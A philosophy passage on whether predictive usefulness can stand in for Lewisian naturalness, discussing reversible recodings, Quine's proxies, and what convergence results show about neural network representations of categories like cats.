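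Predictive usefulness is the closest counterpart to Lewis's naturalness, because it concerns the world and comes in degrees. Cats count as a natural group if knowing that something is a cat tells us a lot about what it will do, so we don't need a long definition of cats in terms of particles. The class of all cats except Ajax, plus the cherry Chad, does slightly worse on this test.

But the same information can be written in many ways. If temperature and pressure summarize a gas, so do their sum and difference, because we can recover the original numbers from them. Every reversible recoding is an equally good summary, including the non-linear ones that made causal abstraction empty. The same is true of some of Quine's proxies, because anyone who knew everything about a cat's cosmic complement could work out everything about the cat. We can use the hypothesis to predict which information a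 network is likely to keep, but we need linearity or sparsity to identify the directions that carry it.

The convergence results are some evidence for the hypothesis, since it leads us to expect agreement on broad categories before fine detail. But shared human data could also explain these results, and the hypothesis's third claim makes the two explanations harder to tell apart, because it predicts that networks will find the categories that people already put into the data. If the hypothesis is true, it explains why a network would have a state that varies with cats. To conclude that the state refers to cats rather than to something that carries the same information, we would still need Lewis's premise that reference favours the more natural candidate.
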